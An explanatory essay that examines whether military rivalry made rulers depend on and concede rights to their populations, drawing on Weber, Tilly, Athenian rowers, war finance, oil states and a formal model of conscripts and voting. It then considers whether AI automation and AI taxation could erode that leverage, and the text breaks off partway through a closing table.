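# Does rivalry between states keep populations politically necessary? From mass armies to AI

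## The claim that war made rulers depend on their people

Bellicist theory, which has a long history in sociology, history and political science, holds that war and preparation for war drove the growth of states and shaped their political institutions. According to one part of the theory, rulers needed soldiers and money to fight other rulers, and ordinary people could refuse to supply them. In return for their cooperation, rulers gave them votes, seats in assemblies, legal protections and, in the twentieth century, pensions and public services. If this is right, some of the rights that citizens of democracies now hold grew out of a military need, so it matters whether that need will last.

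The argument runs through four links:

1. States are rivals. Each ruler faces an external threat, which covers both how likely war is and how much the ruler would lose by defeat.
2. To meet the threat, the ruler needs soldiers and money, and has to get them from the population.
3. People can withhold both. They can desert, evade a tax, refuse a loan or work badly. Whatever the ruler would lose if they did so is their leverage.
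4. The ruler makes a concession to get their cooperation: votes, representation, welfare, taxes on the rich, or simply pay.

The claim holds only if every step in the argument holds. A ruler with no dangerous neighbours has little reason to bargain with the population, and one who can hire foreign soldiers has less reason to. Even people with leverage may not win concessions, because a ruler can answer a refusal by sending troops. Rulers may also concede only wages, which give soldiers no more say in government than they had before.

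### Weber, Hintze and Andreski

In the lectures published as *General Economic History*, the German sociologist Max Weber called the basis of democratization "everywhere purely military in character". In the early cities of Greece and medieval Europe, knightly families governed. Then disciplined foot soldiers proved better at winning battles than aristocratic champions. A city that wanted such infantry needed the cooperation of men outside the aristocracy, and arming them also gave them political power. Weber's examples were the hoplites, the heavy infantry of the Greek cities, and the guild armies of medieval towns. In Italy the *popolo*, the citizens outside the nobility, set up their own officials to protect them against the noble families, much as the Roman plebs had its tribunes.

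"Purely" is too strong, and Weber partly retracted it by adding that money also played a part. The leading men of the *popolo* were rich as well as armed, so it is hard to tell whether the nobles gave way to their wealth or their arms.

In *General Economic History*, Weber drew a second distinction, less famous and probably more useful, between armies whose men bring their own equipment and armies that a lord equips. He argued that in Egypt, Mesopotamia, India and China, kings ran the irrigation works through officials and also kept a monopoly of military force, so no body of self-armed citizens could form a city of its own. These generalizations are sweeping and now a century old, but the underlying point holds up. A ruler may need soldiers badly while the soldiers have little to bargain with, because the ruler owns the horses, food and weapons. Ownership of equipment can't be the whole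 explanation, though, since suffrage in Europe widened most in an age when governments issued the rifles.

The German historian Otto Hintze took up the same relation in a lecture in Dresden in February 1906, published in Spanish as *Organización Militar y Organización del Estado* (2006). He set out to trace how armies and states had changed together, as one continuous process. According to the entry *Otto Hintze* on Kris Yotam's wiki, he held that the state began as a military organization and that army and state were at first nearly the same thing. This claim about the origin of states leaves open who gets a say in them.

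The sociologist Stanislav Andreski came closer to that question in *Military Organization and Society* (1954). Its central idea, quoted in Liberty and Power's *Stanislav Andreski* (2005), is that military organization shapes a society mainly by determining who can use violence. Andreski's best-known concept is the military participation ratio, roughly the share of a population that serves in the military. Social inequality should shrink when war requires a large share of the men and grow when a few specialists are enough. Andreski also considered the "facility of suppression", or how easily those who hold the weapons can put down everyone else, which can cancel the equalizing effect of high participation.

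Writing in 1954, Andreski thought that better transport and communications, and the growing superiority of organized forces over unarmed civilians, would make it fairly easy to hold down the population of the whole world. He also doubted that even the United States would keep its liberal traditions if it came to dominate the world.

Later writers treated military service more openly as an exchange. Yagil Levy describes the bellicist school as holding that citizens make sacrifices in war in return for rewards from the state, but objects that the school has said little about why those rewards vary so much. His objection is fair, because the history would be far more regular if service earned rights at a fixed rate. Levy argues that the rewards depend on what he calls convertibility, the extent to which a group can turn the power it gains from military service into something of value in civilian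 life, above all rights. He thinks five variables affect convertibility, one of which is the participation ratio.

### Strong states and rights for ordinary people

In 1975 the American sociologist Charles Tilly wrote that "war made the state and the state made war", the most quoted sentence in this literature. It is mostly about how war built strong states, though people often cite it as though it covered the whole subject. This section is about the claim that war also won rights for ordinary people. The two claims tend to be confused, but the one about rights can be false even if war did build strong states.

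*War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (Tilly, 1985) is mostly about how war built states. Tilly compared early European rulers to racketeers who sell protection, partly against dangers of their own making. Such a ruler fights rivals abroad, removes rivals at home, protects a circle of clients and takes the means to do so from the population. Each activity creates lasting organizations, including tax offices, police forces, courts and a standing army with its suppliers and clerks. Tilly's classic case is Brandenburg-Prussia, which had few resources but tried to match the armies of larger neighbours. The effort produced an immense state apparatus that militarized and bureaucratized much of German social life, but it did not give eighteenth-century Prussia government by the people.

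In a short passage on rights, Tilly argued that when ordinary people vigorously resisted war making and state making, authorities conceded guarantees of rights, representative institutions and courts of appeal, which limited what rulers could do later. Popular resistance achieved more when part of the ruling class joined it. Because the gentry mobilized against Charles I, the English Revolution affected political institutions in a way that none of the many rebellions under the Tudors had. In this account, war leads to rights indirectly, by making rulers demand more from people, who gain rights through the conflict over those demands. Tilly warned that his essay offered few illustrations and "no evidence worthy of the name".

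In the same essay, Tilly compares European states with those that became independent through decolonization, and this comparison is more relevant here than his famous dictum. He argues that European states built their armies through long struggles with their own subjects, and that the resulting agreements made rulers vulnerable to courts, assemblies and people who could withdraw credit, services or expertise. Many of the newer states got their weapons and military expertise from outside powers. Their rulers could build armies without the same bargaining at home and with little need for their people's consent, and the military came to overshadow every other organization in the country. The comparison is only suggestive, because colonial rule left these countries different from Europe in many other ways.

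Tilly makes the bargaining more explicit in his later book, *Coercion, Capital, and European States*. A 2013 post on Duck of Minerva, a blog on world politics, complained that scholars keep reducing his argument to "more war, more state", when the book says that the result depended on which classes held the men, arms, supplies and money, and on their relations with the ruler. Those classes were reluctant to give these things up without what Tilly calls "strong pressure or compensation". Rulers can fill an army by either means, but only compensation can leave anyone with new rights.

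Even the state-building claim is in dispute. Critics object that conquest has almost vanished, that states now rarely die, and that the theory was built by looking back from the states that survived. Schenoni's *Bringing War Back In* sets out these objections and defends the claim. Much of the dispute is about selection pressure, the tendency of competition to reward states with some arrangements and to weaken or destroy those without them. Paraguay is hard to fit into a simple version of this idea. By Schenoni's account, it had a more capable state than Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay and mobilized more of its people in its war against them from 1864 to 1870. It still lost, and its state survived the defeat. For the claim about rights to hold, rivalry would also have to favour states that share power with their people over states that merely extract from them efficiently, and nothing in the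 dictum implies that it does.

### What "politically necessary" means: the rowers of Athens

A population is politically necessary when rulers cannot do without its cooperation and it could withhold that cooperation. Both conditions have to hold.

The standard example is Athens in the fifth century BC, whose power rested on a fleet of triremes, warships that needed large crews of oarsmen. A short tract called the *Constitution of the Athenians* contains the argument in almost its modern form. It survived among the works of Xenophon, but Osborne explains in *The Old Oligarch* that there is no direct evidence of who wrote it or when. Scholars call the unknown writer the Old Oligarch. He detested democracy and thought it let the worst people do better than the good. But he granted that the poor of Athens were right to have more than the rich, because they manned the ships and so gave the city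 its strength, far more than the hoplites did. He therefore thought it fair that anyone should be able to hold office and speak in public. An opponent of democracy had no obvious reason to invent this point in its favour, so his testimony is better than a democrat's would be. It is also hard to reconcile with the view of Weber, who credited the hoplites.

Rosenbloom notes that several modern historians reject the idea that Athenian democracy depended on naval power, and that a trireme was on its face a rigid hierarchy, with citizens on deck and in the top tier of oars, and foreigners and slaves probably below. On some ships slaves made up more than half of the rowers. The definition has its second half because of these slaves, who were as useful to Athens as the citizen rowers but could hardly refuse to row and had no vote. At most, they seem to have been treated less strictly. The *Constitution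 of the Athenians* includes a complaint that nobody in Athens could strike a slave or a resident foreigner, and attributes this partly to the money owners took from their slaves' earnings and partly to the city's need of foreigners for its trades and its fleet.

The citizen rowers used their leverage in 411 BC, after a group known as the Four Hundred replaced the democracy with an oligarchy while much of the fleet lay at the island of Samos. The men there rejected the oligarchy, formed their own democratic government and removed the generals and ship commanders they suspected of collusion. Rosenbloom recounts that the crew of the *Paralos*, all free citizens, played a leading part. Because Athens had by then been a democracy for decades, the episode is good evidence that rowers could defend political rights but much weaker evidence that rowing had won them those rights.

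Modern states called on far more people for war than Athens did. A mass army enlists a large share of adult men, usually by conscription, which is compulsory, temporary military service by citizens for little or no pay. Mass mobilization includes war work and war taxation as well as fighting. In the world wars it affected most households in the countries involved, so if the four links ever held firmly for whole populations, they should have done so then.

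### If machines can fight, produce and pay

Artificial intelligence could make substitution possible, meaning that machines replace people and achieve the same military or economic result. States would still be rivals, and rulers would still need armed force and money. But the second half of link two, that the ruler has to get these things from the population, could stop being true. If machines did the fighting and the work, and the income from them funded the state, a refusal to serve or to pay taxes would do the ruler little harm. People might keep the vote for a while, but they would have lost the leverage that is supposed to have won it. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests that a state's ability to produce weapons may no longer depend on its popularity, and that taxes on a broad base of workers may come to matter less than control of automated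 infrastructure.

Machines might replace soldiers long before they replace taxpayers. People would then lose one kind of leverage but keep another. Or a country might need very few people at the front but many in the factories that supply it, where workers could strike.

One answer is that great powers will still need large numbers of people to compete with each other, so rulers will still have to secure those people's cooperation. The other is that a state will be able to win that competition with computing power, capital and automated production, whether or not most of its people cooperate.

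## War taxes and the leverage of taxpayers

Most of the people who paid for Europe's early modern wars never fought in them, but rulers could need their money as badly as they needed soldiers. When a neighbour raised more troops, a ruler had to match them or risk defeat, and needed a new tax because royal lands and customary dues didn't bring in enough. Taxpayers could resist the tax without revolting. A merchant could move stock to another port, a landowner could understate the harvest, and a village could hide its grain or pay late. The ruler could send soldiers with the collectors, but soldiers cost money, and frightened people hid more. If an assembly of taxpayers agreed to the tax and helped assess it, the ruler collected more money at less expense. The assembly could bargain for regular meetings, a say over spending, or a service its members wanted in exchange.

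Suppose, for illustration, that a tax would bring in 100 if everyone paid in full. By force, the ruler collects 60 and spends 25 on collection, which leaves 35. With consent, the ruler collects 85 and spends 5, which leaves 80. The difference of 45 is the taxpayers' leverage, and a ruler who cared only about revenue would give up no more than that for their consent. The leverage shrinks if collecting by force becomes cheaper or the ruler finds other revenue. It also shrinks when the war ends, and a ruler who can manage without the tax may stop calling the assembly.

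The political scientist Margaret Levi called tax payment by consent "quasi-voluntary compliance". It is voluntary because people choose to pay, but only "quasi" because the state punishes those it catches not paying. In Levi's account, people pay if they expect the ruler to deliver what the tax is for and expect others to pay as well. Someone who doubts either has a good reason to cheat, however much they support the war. *Military Rivalries, Alliances and Taxation* (Goenaga and von Hagen-Jamar, 2016) draws on Levi to argue that rulers whom nobody can restrain can take more at first, but ruin their chances of a lasting agreement by doing so. Rulers who answer to an assembly raise taxes more slowly, but can raise more in the long run because they can make a credible commitment, which is a promise they will still have reason to keep when it falls due.

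From the high Middle Ages, parliaments in the major European states controlled the extraordinary taxes that wars required, but monarchs decided how to spend the money. Parliaments that consented to a tax therefore did not necessarily gain control over the war.

Which rulers bargained, and with whom, depended a good deal on what they could tax. Tilly distinguished three paths. On the coercion-intensive path, taken by Russia and Brandenburg-Prussia, there were few rich towns and little cash, so rulers squeezed peasants for men and produce and relied on landlords to keep the peasants in place. On the capital-intensive path, taken by places like Venice and the Dutch Republic, rulers borrowed from merchants and hired ships and soldiers, and the merchants largely ran the state. France and England combined the two, which Tilly called capitalized coercion. The tax bargain is easiest to see where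 there was a lot of movable wealth, but there it mostly gave power to the owners of that wealth. Peasants who paid a salt tax also helped fund wars, but they usually got no seat in an assembly in return. Bargaining over taxes therefore explains parliaments of property owners better than it explains universal suffrage.

### Paying for war without asking the taxpayer

Poast (2015), in *Central banks at war*, cites a finding that 93 percent of states did some borrowing to meet the cost of war. Borrowing doesn't have to weaken taxpayers' leverage, because a loan can be a tax bargain spread over a longer time. Whether it does depends largely on who the lenders are.

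Queralt, in *War, International Finance, and Fiscal Capacity in the Long Run*, compares wars funded by taxes with wars funded by foreign loans. Taxing for war makes a state better at assessing wealth and checking that people pay, and it makes rulers more likely to share power with taxpayers. Both changes help keep the tax system strong after the war. Foreign loans have no such lasting effect if the borrower defaults and the lenders then write off the debt or accept something other than tax money.

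Queralt gives the history in *Foreign Loans and State Weakening*, a Broadstreet blog post summarizing his book *Pawned States*. Before 1800, European rulers borrowed mostly from their own subjects, who could jointly refuse new loans or even back a rival for the throne. Rulers therefore had strong reasons to build a tax system that could repay these lenders. After the Napoleonic Wars, investors in London began lending to dozens of new or previously isolated countries, on terms about as good as European monarchs had got before 1800. They took public assets, such as state-owned firms, as security, and if a borrower defaulted, they ran those assets until they had their money back. Each default left the government with less to tax. Queralt's evidence includes the terms of more than 700 loans floated in London between 1858 and 1914, in which pledging assets lowered the premium that poorer countries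 paid.

Wars were common outside Western Europe in the nineteenth century, so if war alone built strong tax states, there should have been many more of them. Queralt argues that foreign loans let rulers fund wars without expanding tax collection or giving taxpayers a say. He also finds that unstable countries with weak tax systems and few checks on the ruler were more inclined to borrow abroad, which makes it hard to know how much of their later weakness the loans caused. Meiji Japan borrowed abroad and still built a strong tax system, which Queralt attributes to its existing domestic credit markets.

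Rulers can also get money from allied governments, which makes them less dependent on their own subjects' wealth. Over the past two centuries, official loans and grants between states have often exceeded all private cross-border lending, especially in wars and financial crises, and have at times saved the recipient from defeat.

Modern democracies have also avoided the tax bargain by borrowing instead of raising taxes. Adam Smith complained in 1776 that people who lived far from the fighting enjoyed reading about it in the newspapers and felt hardly any inconvenience. He wanted taxes to pay for wars so that the public would have a reason to want peace. Kreps and Rao (2021), in *The Modern State*, argue that the United States did roughly what Smith wanted for about a century and then stopped. In the Civil War, the Union introduced an income tax of 3 percent on incomes above $800, while the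 Confederacy relied far more on debt and printing money and had inflation of 9,000 percent by the end. The United States taxed heavily in both world wars, with steep rates on the rich. It paid for the entire Korean War with taxes, and in August 1950 Gallup found that 70 percent of Americans were willing to pay more tax for the military.

That willingness faded as Korea turned into a limited war without a clear goal, and President Truman gave up on further war taxes. Lyndon Johnson put off a tax for the Vietnam War as long as possible because he thought talking about its cost would lead Congress to reject his social programmes. His 10 percent surcharge of 1968 was the last American war tax. In late 2009 three House Democrats proposed a surtax to pay for the troop surge in Afghanistan, but members of both parties opposed it so firmly that it got almost no debate.

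Kreps and Rao think that debt cut the public off from these wars and allowed them to drag on. This may be right, but a volunteer army and fairly low American casualties could have had the same effect, and we can't separate these causes by looking at only one country's history. Presidents avoided war taxes because they expected taxpayers to punish them, which means that taxpayers still had leverage and that governments arranged their finances to avoid it. Governments still depended on taxpayers when they borrowed, since investors buy government bonds because they expect people to go on paying taxes for decades.

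### Statistical tests of war, territory and taxes

The best-known part of bellicist theory, that war made European states bigger, now has fairly good statistical support. Political scientists compared maps of Europe's borders at five-year intervals from 1490 to 1790 with a list of 346 wars between states. They counted a gain of land as war-related only if the state took it from an opponent during a war or immediately afterwards. They measured the concentration of territory by the chance that two randomly chosen places belonged to the same state, which rose from 0.09 to 0.23 over the three centuries. In pairs of states, larger states gained from smaller ones mainly in wartime, and states that had conquered land before tended to conquer more. The results for single countries were weaker. Once the researchers controlled for fixed differences between countries, they could no longer distinguish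 the effect of past conquests on new gains from zero, although it held up in the data on pairs.

This is a test of whether war moved borders. It doesn't measure taxes, assemblies or votes, so it can't support the claim that rulers shared power to get money. If anything, its cases fit that claim poorly, because war accounted for most of the territorial growth of both Prussia and Russia, and neither let its taxpayers govern.

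Tests that measure revenue give much more mixed results. In 27 European and American states between 1816 and 1913, being at war had no clear effect on government revenue in the years that followed, and the estimates rule out a rise of half a percent of GDP or more. Each additional 100,000 battle deaths was associated with a rise of about 0.8 percentage points in revenue as a share of GDP, but the average war in the data killed fewer than 9,000 soldiers. The association also disappears without four exceptional conflicts: the American Civil War, the Franco-Prussian War, the War of the Triple Alliance and Colombia's Thousand Days' War. The same data partly support Queralt, because wars between states raised revenue only where governments couldn't borrow abroad, and even then the increase soon faded.

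Goenaga and von Hagen-Jamar study how the threat from rivals affects taxes in different kinds of state, which is closer to the question here. Their data cover 1820 to 2006, with about 4,900 observations, each for one country in one year. They measure the threat to a country by adding up the strength of all its military rivals, using an index of population, industry, energy use and military resources, and they measure the strength of its allies the same way. They then examine how taxes per person vary with both, and whether the country's degree of democracy makes a difference.

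After 1945, having strong rivals was associated with lower taxes in democracies that had powerful allies, and with higher taxes in autocracies that had them. There was little sign of this pattern before 1939. Goenaga and von Hagen-Jamar suggest that voters in protected democracies took the savings from shared defence first as tax cuts and later as schools, health care and pensions, while protected autocrats used their safety to take more from their people. Their models don't test the conjecture about later social spending. They also call all their results preliminary, because the margins of error change a lot with the method. When they account for similarities between observations from the same country, several estimates become too uncertain to rely on, but the difference between democracies and autocracies after 1945 remains.

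If that difference is real, it complicates the bellicist story. An alliance reduces a government's need for its own people's military effort, yet people in democracies seem to have benefited from it. They already had the vote and could use it to decide what happened to the money, whereas the people who did badly had no vote when the need for them fell.

### If the money no longer comes from wages

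Governments in rich countries get much of their revenue from taxing people's work. In 2022, personal income taxes and social security contributions each brought in roughly a quarter of all tax revenue on average across the OECD, an organization of mostly rich democracies. The US federal government relies on them even more. In the 2024 fiscal year, it got about half of its revenue from individual income taxes and about a third from payroll taxes. Some of the income tax falls on dividends, capital gains and business profits, so taxes on wages probably supplied about two-thirds of federal revenue. These figures leave out the sales taxes workers pay out of their wages.

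Most measures show labour's share of income in the United States declining since about 2000, although *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) puts it at around 60 percent of GDP and describes it as remarkably stable for over a century. The decline began long before companies could replace office workers with AI, and it has not brought the country close to a point where wages no longer matter.

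A government would feel a shift from wages to profits quite quickly, however, because it taxes them so differently. According to *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), about a third of what it costs to employ someone goes in tax. If an AI agent takes over the job, the same value turns up as profit or as a rise in the price of shares, which governments tax far less. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, take a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that a government could ever raise by taxing labour:

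$$\max \frac{\text{labour tax revenue}}{\text{GDP}} = \frac{1-\alpha}{1+\varepsilon(1-\alpha)}$$

Here α is capital's share of income, so 1 − α is labour's share, and ε is how strongly people cut back their taxable work when the tax on it rises. If people didn't respond, ε would be zero and the government could in principle take everything labour earns. With capital's share at 0.4 and ε at an illustrative 0.5, the ceiling is about 46 percent of GDP. If capital's share rises to 0.8, the ceiling drops to about 18 percent, well below the roughly one third of GDP that rich countries now raise in tax. At 0.95 it is about 5 percent.

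The government would then have to get most of its money elsewhere, most obviously from AI profits. That could keep it solvent, but it would also make it something like a rentier state, which lives mainly on income such as oil revenue rather than on taxing its people's work. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such a state would have little incentive to ensure its citizens were represented. In their view, people influence governments openly by voting, and less visibly because the state can't function without their labour. The second kind of influence is easy to overlook because every modern society has had it, and they expect voting to count for less once it is gone.

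Irwin and colleagues explicitly make the comparison with oil but get an important part of it wrong. They say that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because the state has no reason to look after them. This is a fair description of Venezuela in recent years, but it is false of Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil money has paid for free health care, subsidized fuel and a great many government jobs. The main thing citizens of the Gulf monarchies lack is political power. If AI states went the same way, their people might be comfortable but have no means of objecting if the state withdrew those comforts.

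### Oil states that faced a military threat

Iraq and Iran in the 1980s are a good test of whether rivalry would make a rentier state bargain with its population. Both had large oil revenues, and they fought each other for eight years in a war that threatened both regimes. Oil states at peace can't settle the question, because nobody is forcing them to mobilize.

Iraq at first tried to shield its people from the war with Iran altogether. Saddam Hussein used the country's foreign reserves to keep building projects going and shops full. When Iranian attacks and the closure of a pipeline through Syria cut oil exports, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait supplied tens of billions of dollars in loans and other aid. The government gave the families of dead soldiers land, cars and pensions, and it executed deserters. More than a million Egyptians came to do the jobs that Iraqi soldiers had left. The regime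 came closest to a political bargain with the Kurds. In late 1983, with his army badly stretched, Saddam opened talks on autonomy with one of the main Kurdish parties. The talks had failed by early 1985, and in 1988, as the pressure from Iran eased, his forces killed tens of thousands of Kurds in the Anfal campaign. A promise of autonomy would have been worth very little to the Kurds after the war, which makes this an extreme case of the problem of credible commitment.

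Iran had less foreign help and relied more on its population, including hundreds of thousands of volunteers. Its government rationed basic goods so that poor households could afford them, extended clinics into the countryside, and gave the families of the dead money and reserved university places. It held elections throughout the war, but these came from the 1979 revolution, not the war. The regime also banned rival parties during the war, and in 1988 it executed thousands of political prisoners. By then fewer men were volunteering, which was one of several reasons the leadership accepted a ceasefire. Iranians who declined to volunteer therefore had leverage over the war, and perhaps over welfare, but they gained no more power over who governed them.

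The Gulf monarchies have faced a milder threat and have had American protection. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates both introduced conscription in 2014, and Kuwait brought it back under a law that took effect in 2017. Their motives seem to have been mixed, since officials talked about discipline and national identity as well as defence. The Emirates also hired foreign soldiers, and in 2015 sent hundreds of Latin Americans, most of them Colombian, to the war in Yemen.

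Political concessions are hard to find. The Emirates widened the electorate for half the seats on their advisory council, from under 7,000 people in 2006 to about 130,000 in 2011 and more than 330,000 in 2019. But this began well before conscription, and the council can't make laws. Qatar held its first national elections to a legislative council in 2021 and abolished them by referendum three years later. Kuwait's emir suspended the country's parliament, which had been the strongest in the region, in 2024. The Emirates introduced a value-added tax in 2018, but no representation followed.

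These are only a few countries, and all of them were authoritarian before the threat arrived. Still, each ruler had outside money and spent it on benefits, foreign labour or hired soldiers before giving up any political control. This is roughly what we would expect if taxpayers have less leverage when a ruler needs their money less. It also suggests that rivalry alone may not protect people in a state funded by AI profits.

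### Taxing AI while people can still vote

Economists and AI researchers have proposed a range of new taxes to replace lost revenue from wages. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) lists a general tax on capital income, a progressive wealth tax, and taxes on robots, the chips that run AI and the use of AI models. Most of the proposals made in 2026 are for some version of a tax on AI use, often called a token tax after the small chunks of text that language models process and that companies use to bill customers.

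Irwin and colleagues favour a version in which the AI company pays the customer's country a percentage of the price of each use. The firms that own the data centres would check the number of tokens, because they can see how much computing a model uses and the tax authority can't. Poor countries that buy AI from abroad would get some revenue from this tax, whereas revenue from a tax on profits would mostly go to the countries where the AI companies are based, or to wherever they had moved their profits.

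*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* reports the writer Dave Friedman's objections to taxing tokens. Providers decide how to cut text into tokens, so they could reduce the count without changing the service. The price per token has also been falling about two-hundred-fold a year, so a fixed charge per token would soon be either crushing or trivial. Taxing a percentage of the price, as Irwin and colleagues propose, deals with much of this. It does less to address Friedman's objection that a tax on domestic providers favours foreign ones, because a government would need foreign data centres to report their sales honestly. Companies that run models on their own machines are a further problem, which Irwin and colleagues leave for later research.

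Proposals also differ on whose use of AI to tax. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) considers a tax on companies' use of AI to discourage them from replacing workers, and notes that taxing only models bought from outside could push firms to build their own. Irwin and colleagues would exempt sales to businesses and tax only final consumers, to avoid discouraging investment. A company that replaced its accountants with AI might therefore owe tax under the first scheme but not the second. The International Monetary Fund and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, prefer broader taxes on capital or consumption to a tax specifically on AI. This seems a sensible way to raise money, because governments would not have to decide which profits came from AI.

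None of these taxes would restore the leverage of ordinary people. If AI companies pay, the state has to worry about losing those companies' cooperation. If consumers pay but get most of their income from government benefits, the government loses only money it had given them when they stop spending.

One objection is that people don't need leverage as taxpayers as long as they have the vote. A majority can elect a government that taxes capital, or that buys shares in AI companies and pays everyone a dividend, and politicians who refuse will lose office. The usual example is Norway, which was a stable democracy long before it found oil in 1969. Its voters have kept control of the proceeds, most of which go into a public fund. But Norway also taxes its people's work heavily, so it has never been a full rentier state, and its government would be in serious trouble if Norwegians stopped working.

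Timor-Leste, which became independent in 2002, comes closer to the case in question. Petroleum money has paid for most of its budget, yet its people have voted governments out of office in competitive elections. So a state can fund itself mostly from rents for two decades and remain a democracy, contrary to the strong version of the rentier argument. But Timor-Leste is a small country with a tiny army, and no rival has pressed it to spend the oil money on weapons.

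## Why rulers might offer votes to conscripts

An army can force a man to serve more easily than it can force him to fight well. He can hang back, keep his head down or surrender early, often without his officers noticing. *War and Endogenous Democracy* (Ticchi and Vindigni, 2008) presents a mathematical model of how this could affect politics. In the model, a rich elite has to promise its conscripts a reward to make them fight hard, but they have reason to doubt that the elite will keep its promise after the war. The elite offers them the vote when that is the only promise they will believe.

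The idea that citizens earn rights by serving in the military is much older. *Martial Origins of Democracy*, by Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, calls it the quid-pro-quo mechanism. Ticchi and Vindigni add a reason for the elite to keep its side of the bargain in peacetime, which they say earlier writers such as Weber and Andreski did not provide.

### The players and the order of moves

In the model, a rich minority governs at the start and a poorer majority has no vote. When war comes, all the poorer citizens serve and none of the elite do. Everyone cares only about income, except that fighting hard also lowers a citizen's welfare by a fixed amount, through fear, exhaustion and danger. Ticchi and Vindigni count work on the home front as part of the fighting effort, so their conscripts include the women who replaced men in the factories.

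The government levies a single tax, at the same rate on everyone's income, and hands out the revenue in equal payments. The rich therefore pay in more than they get back. Above a certain rate, the tax would severely damage the economy, so nobody sets it higher. Each war is followed by a dangerous peace, when another war is fairly likely. If none breaks out, the country enters a safer peace. If it ever loses a war, the enemy takes a fixed share of everyone's income from then on.

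Each period runs in this order:

1. Everyone learns whether the country is at war.
2. If it is at peace, the elite decides whether to extend the vote.
3. The government announces the tax and the payments. In wartime, the elite can also promise to extend the vote when the war ends.
4. In wartime, each citizen decides whether to fight hard. The country wins if enough of them do, and otherwise it loses.
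5. The government collects the tax and makes the payments. The army catches some of the shirkers, who never receive another payment.

Ticchi and Vindigni assume that the elite can't extend the vote during a war, because rulers fear that doing so would make unrest worse. However, the British Parliament widened the vote in February 1918, nine months before the armistice.

### When a conscript fights hard

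A conscript knows that his own effort won't decide the war. He would suffer from a defeat, but this gives him no reason to take risks, because the country will win or lose whatever he does. He fights hard only if he could lose something of his own by shirking:

$$\beta \, p \, (V_{\text{good}} - V_{\text{caught}}) \geq e$$

Here *e* is the burden on him of fighting hard, and *p* is the chance that the army catches him if he doesn't. *V*<sub>good</sub> is the value of his future if he stays in good standing, and *V*<sub>caught</sub> is its value if he has permanently lost his payments. The discount factor β, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much he cares about the next period compared with this one. If officers catch few shirkers, the reward has to be large.

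This period's payment doesn't appear in the condition, because he receives it whether or not he shirks. Only future payments can motivate him, so he has to trust whoever will control them.

In another possible outcome, every conscript expects the others to shirk, so none fights. Ticchi and Vindigni set this outcome aside and study whichever of the others is best for the elite. This choice makes democracy as rare as it can be in the model.

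### What the elite gets from each choice

In wartime the elite can choose to concede nothing, to promise money or to promise democracy. Let *Y* be the income of one elite member, *ȳ* the average income in the country, τ the highest feasible tax rate and *L* the share of income lost in a defeat.

If the elite concedes nothing, the conscripts shirk and the country loses. An elite member keeps a full income during the war and afterwards lives on what the enemy leaves:

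$$\text{Concede nothing:} \quad Y + \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}(1-L)\,Y$$

The fraction β/(1 − β) adds up all the later periods, each of which counts for a little less than the one before. If the elite promises democracy and keeps its word, the country wins, and the new voters set the tax at its ceiling in every period after the war:

$$\text{Democratize:} \quad Y + \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\left[(1-\tau)\,Y + \tau\,\bar{y}\right]$$

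The third choice is to stay in power and pay the conscripts:

$$\text{Redistribute:} \quad Y + \beta R$$

*R* is the value of an elite member's income from the next period on, after the smallest payments that will make conscripts fight. These payments are usually smaller than what voters would take, so the elite prefers paying conscripts to giving them the vote, if the conscripts believe they will be paid.

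The elite could win the war and then break its promise. Citizens could respond only by refusing to fight hard in the next war, so the elite would keep its full income until then and lose it afterwards. It will therefore keep its promise only if breaking it would leave it worse off, which depends on how much it would lose in a defeat and how soon another war is likely.

An elite that promises citizens money must keep paying in every period. It has good reason to do so just after a war, when the next one may be close, but it is tempted to stop after a long peace, when the threat is remote. The vote gives citizens more security because the elite has to keep that promise only once, in the dangerous period right after the war. After that, citizens set the taxes themselves. If all periods of peace were equally dangerous, the vote would add no security, because an elite willing to hand over power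 would be just as willing to keep paying the same amount.

### Why votes come at an intermediate threat

If defeat would do the elite little harm, it concedes nothing and accepts the risk. If defeat would be ruinous, the elite will keep paying conscripts even through a long peace. Conscripts know this, so they accept money and the elite keeps power. The elite offers the vote only between these extremes, where defeat is bad enough for it to hand over power just after a war but not bad enough to keep it paying through a long peace. Even then, it offers the vote only if fighting is enough of a burden on conscripts that small payments won't satisfy them.

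Ticchi and Vindigni use this result to explain why Germany built a welfare state long before it became a democracy. Prussia had no natural frontiers. After Napoleon defeated it at Jena in 1806, it abolished serfdom and introduced conscription, and in the 1880s Bismarck's government added sickness, accident and old-age insurance. Prussia's voting system, which gave the rich far more weight, kept its elite in power throughout. Britain and the United States, protected by the sea, faced less danger and widened the vote. In twentieth-century Latin America, wars were too limited to force elites into concessions of either kind.

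These cases are weaker support than they seem. Ticchi and Vindigni infer how much each country stood to lose from defeat from its geography instead of measuring it, and they already knew how each case turned out. When France returned to universal conscription and became a democracy in the 1870s, it shared a land border with Germany and had just lost a war to it, so votes seem to have followed a severe threat. The Kaiser also promised Prussians an equal vote in 1917, during the most dangerous war Germany had ever fought. The model can accommodate this if total war had made fighting so terrible that conscripts no longer trusted the elite to pay them enough. But without measurements of either the threat or the hardship of fighting, the model can be made to fit almost any outcome.

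### An example with numbers

This example uses invented figures, none of them from Ticchi and Vindigni. Suppose the elite are a fifth of the population and earn 5 each, while the other citizens earn 1 each, so the average income is 1.8. The highest feasible tax is 40 percent. Under democracy, an elite member pays 2 in tax and gets 0.72 back, a net loss of 0.4 × (5 − 1.8) = 1.28 in every period. A citizen pays 0.4 and gets the same 0.72 back, a gain of 0.32.

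A loss of 1.28 is 25.6 percent of an elite member's income, so the elite prefers democracy to certain defeat only if defeat would cost more than that. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the conscripts also have to believe the promise. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, and the chance of war in the next period is 50 percent just after a war and 10 percent in a safer peace. The elite will then keep a promise of democracy only if defeat would cost it at least 43 percent of its income.

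Whether the elite keeps a promise of money also depends on how large the payments must be. If fighting hard is as bad for a conscript as losing 1.8 periods' income, and the army catches half of the shirkers, the elite will keep up the necessary payments only if it would lose at least 57 percent in a defeat.

| Share of income lost in a defeat | What the elite does |
|---|---|
| Below 25.6% | Accepts defeat, which costs it less than democracy would |
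| 25.6% to 43% | Accepts defeat, because conscripts wouldn't believe its promises |
| 43% to 57% | Promises the vote, and grants it after the war |
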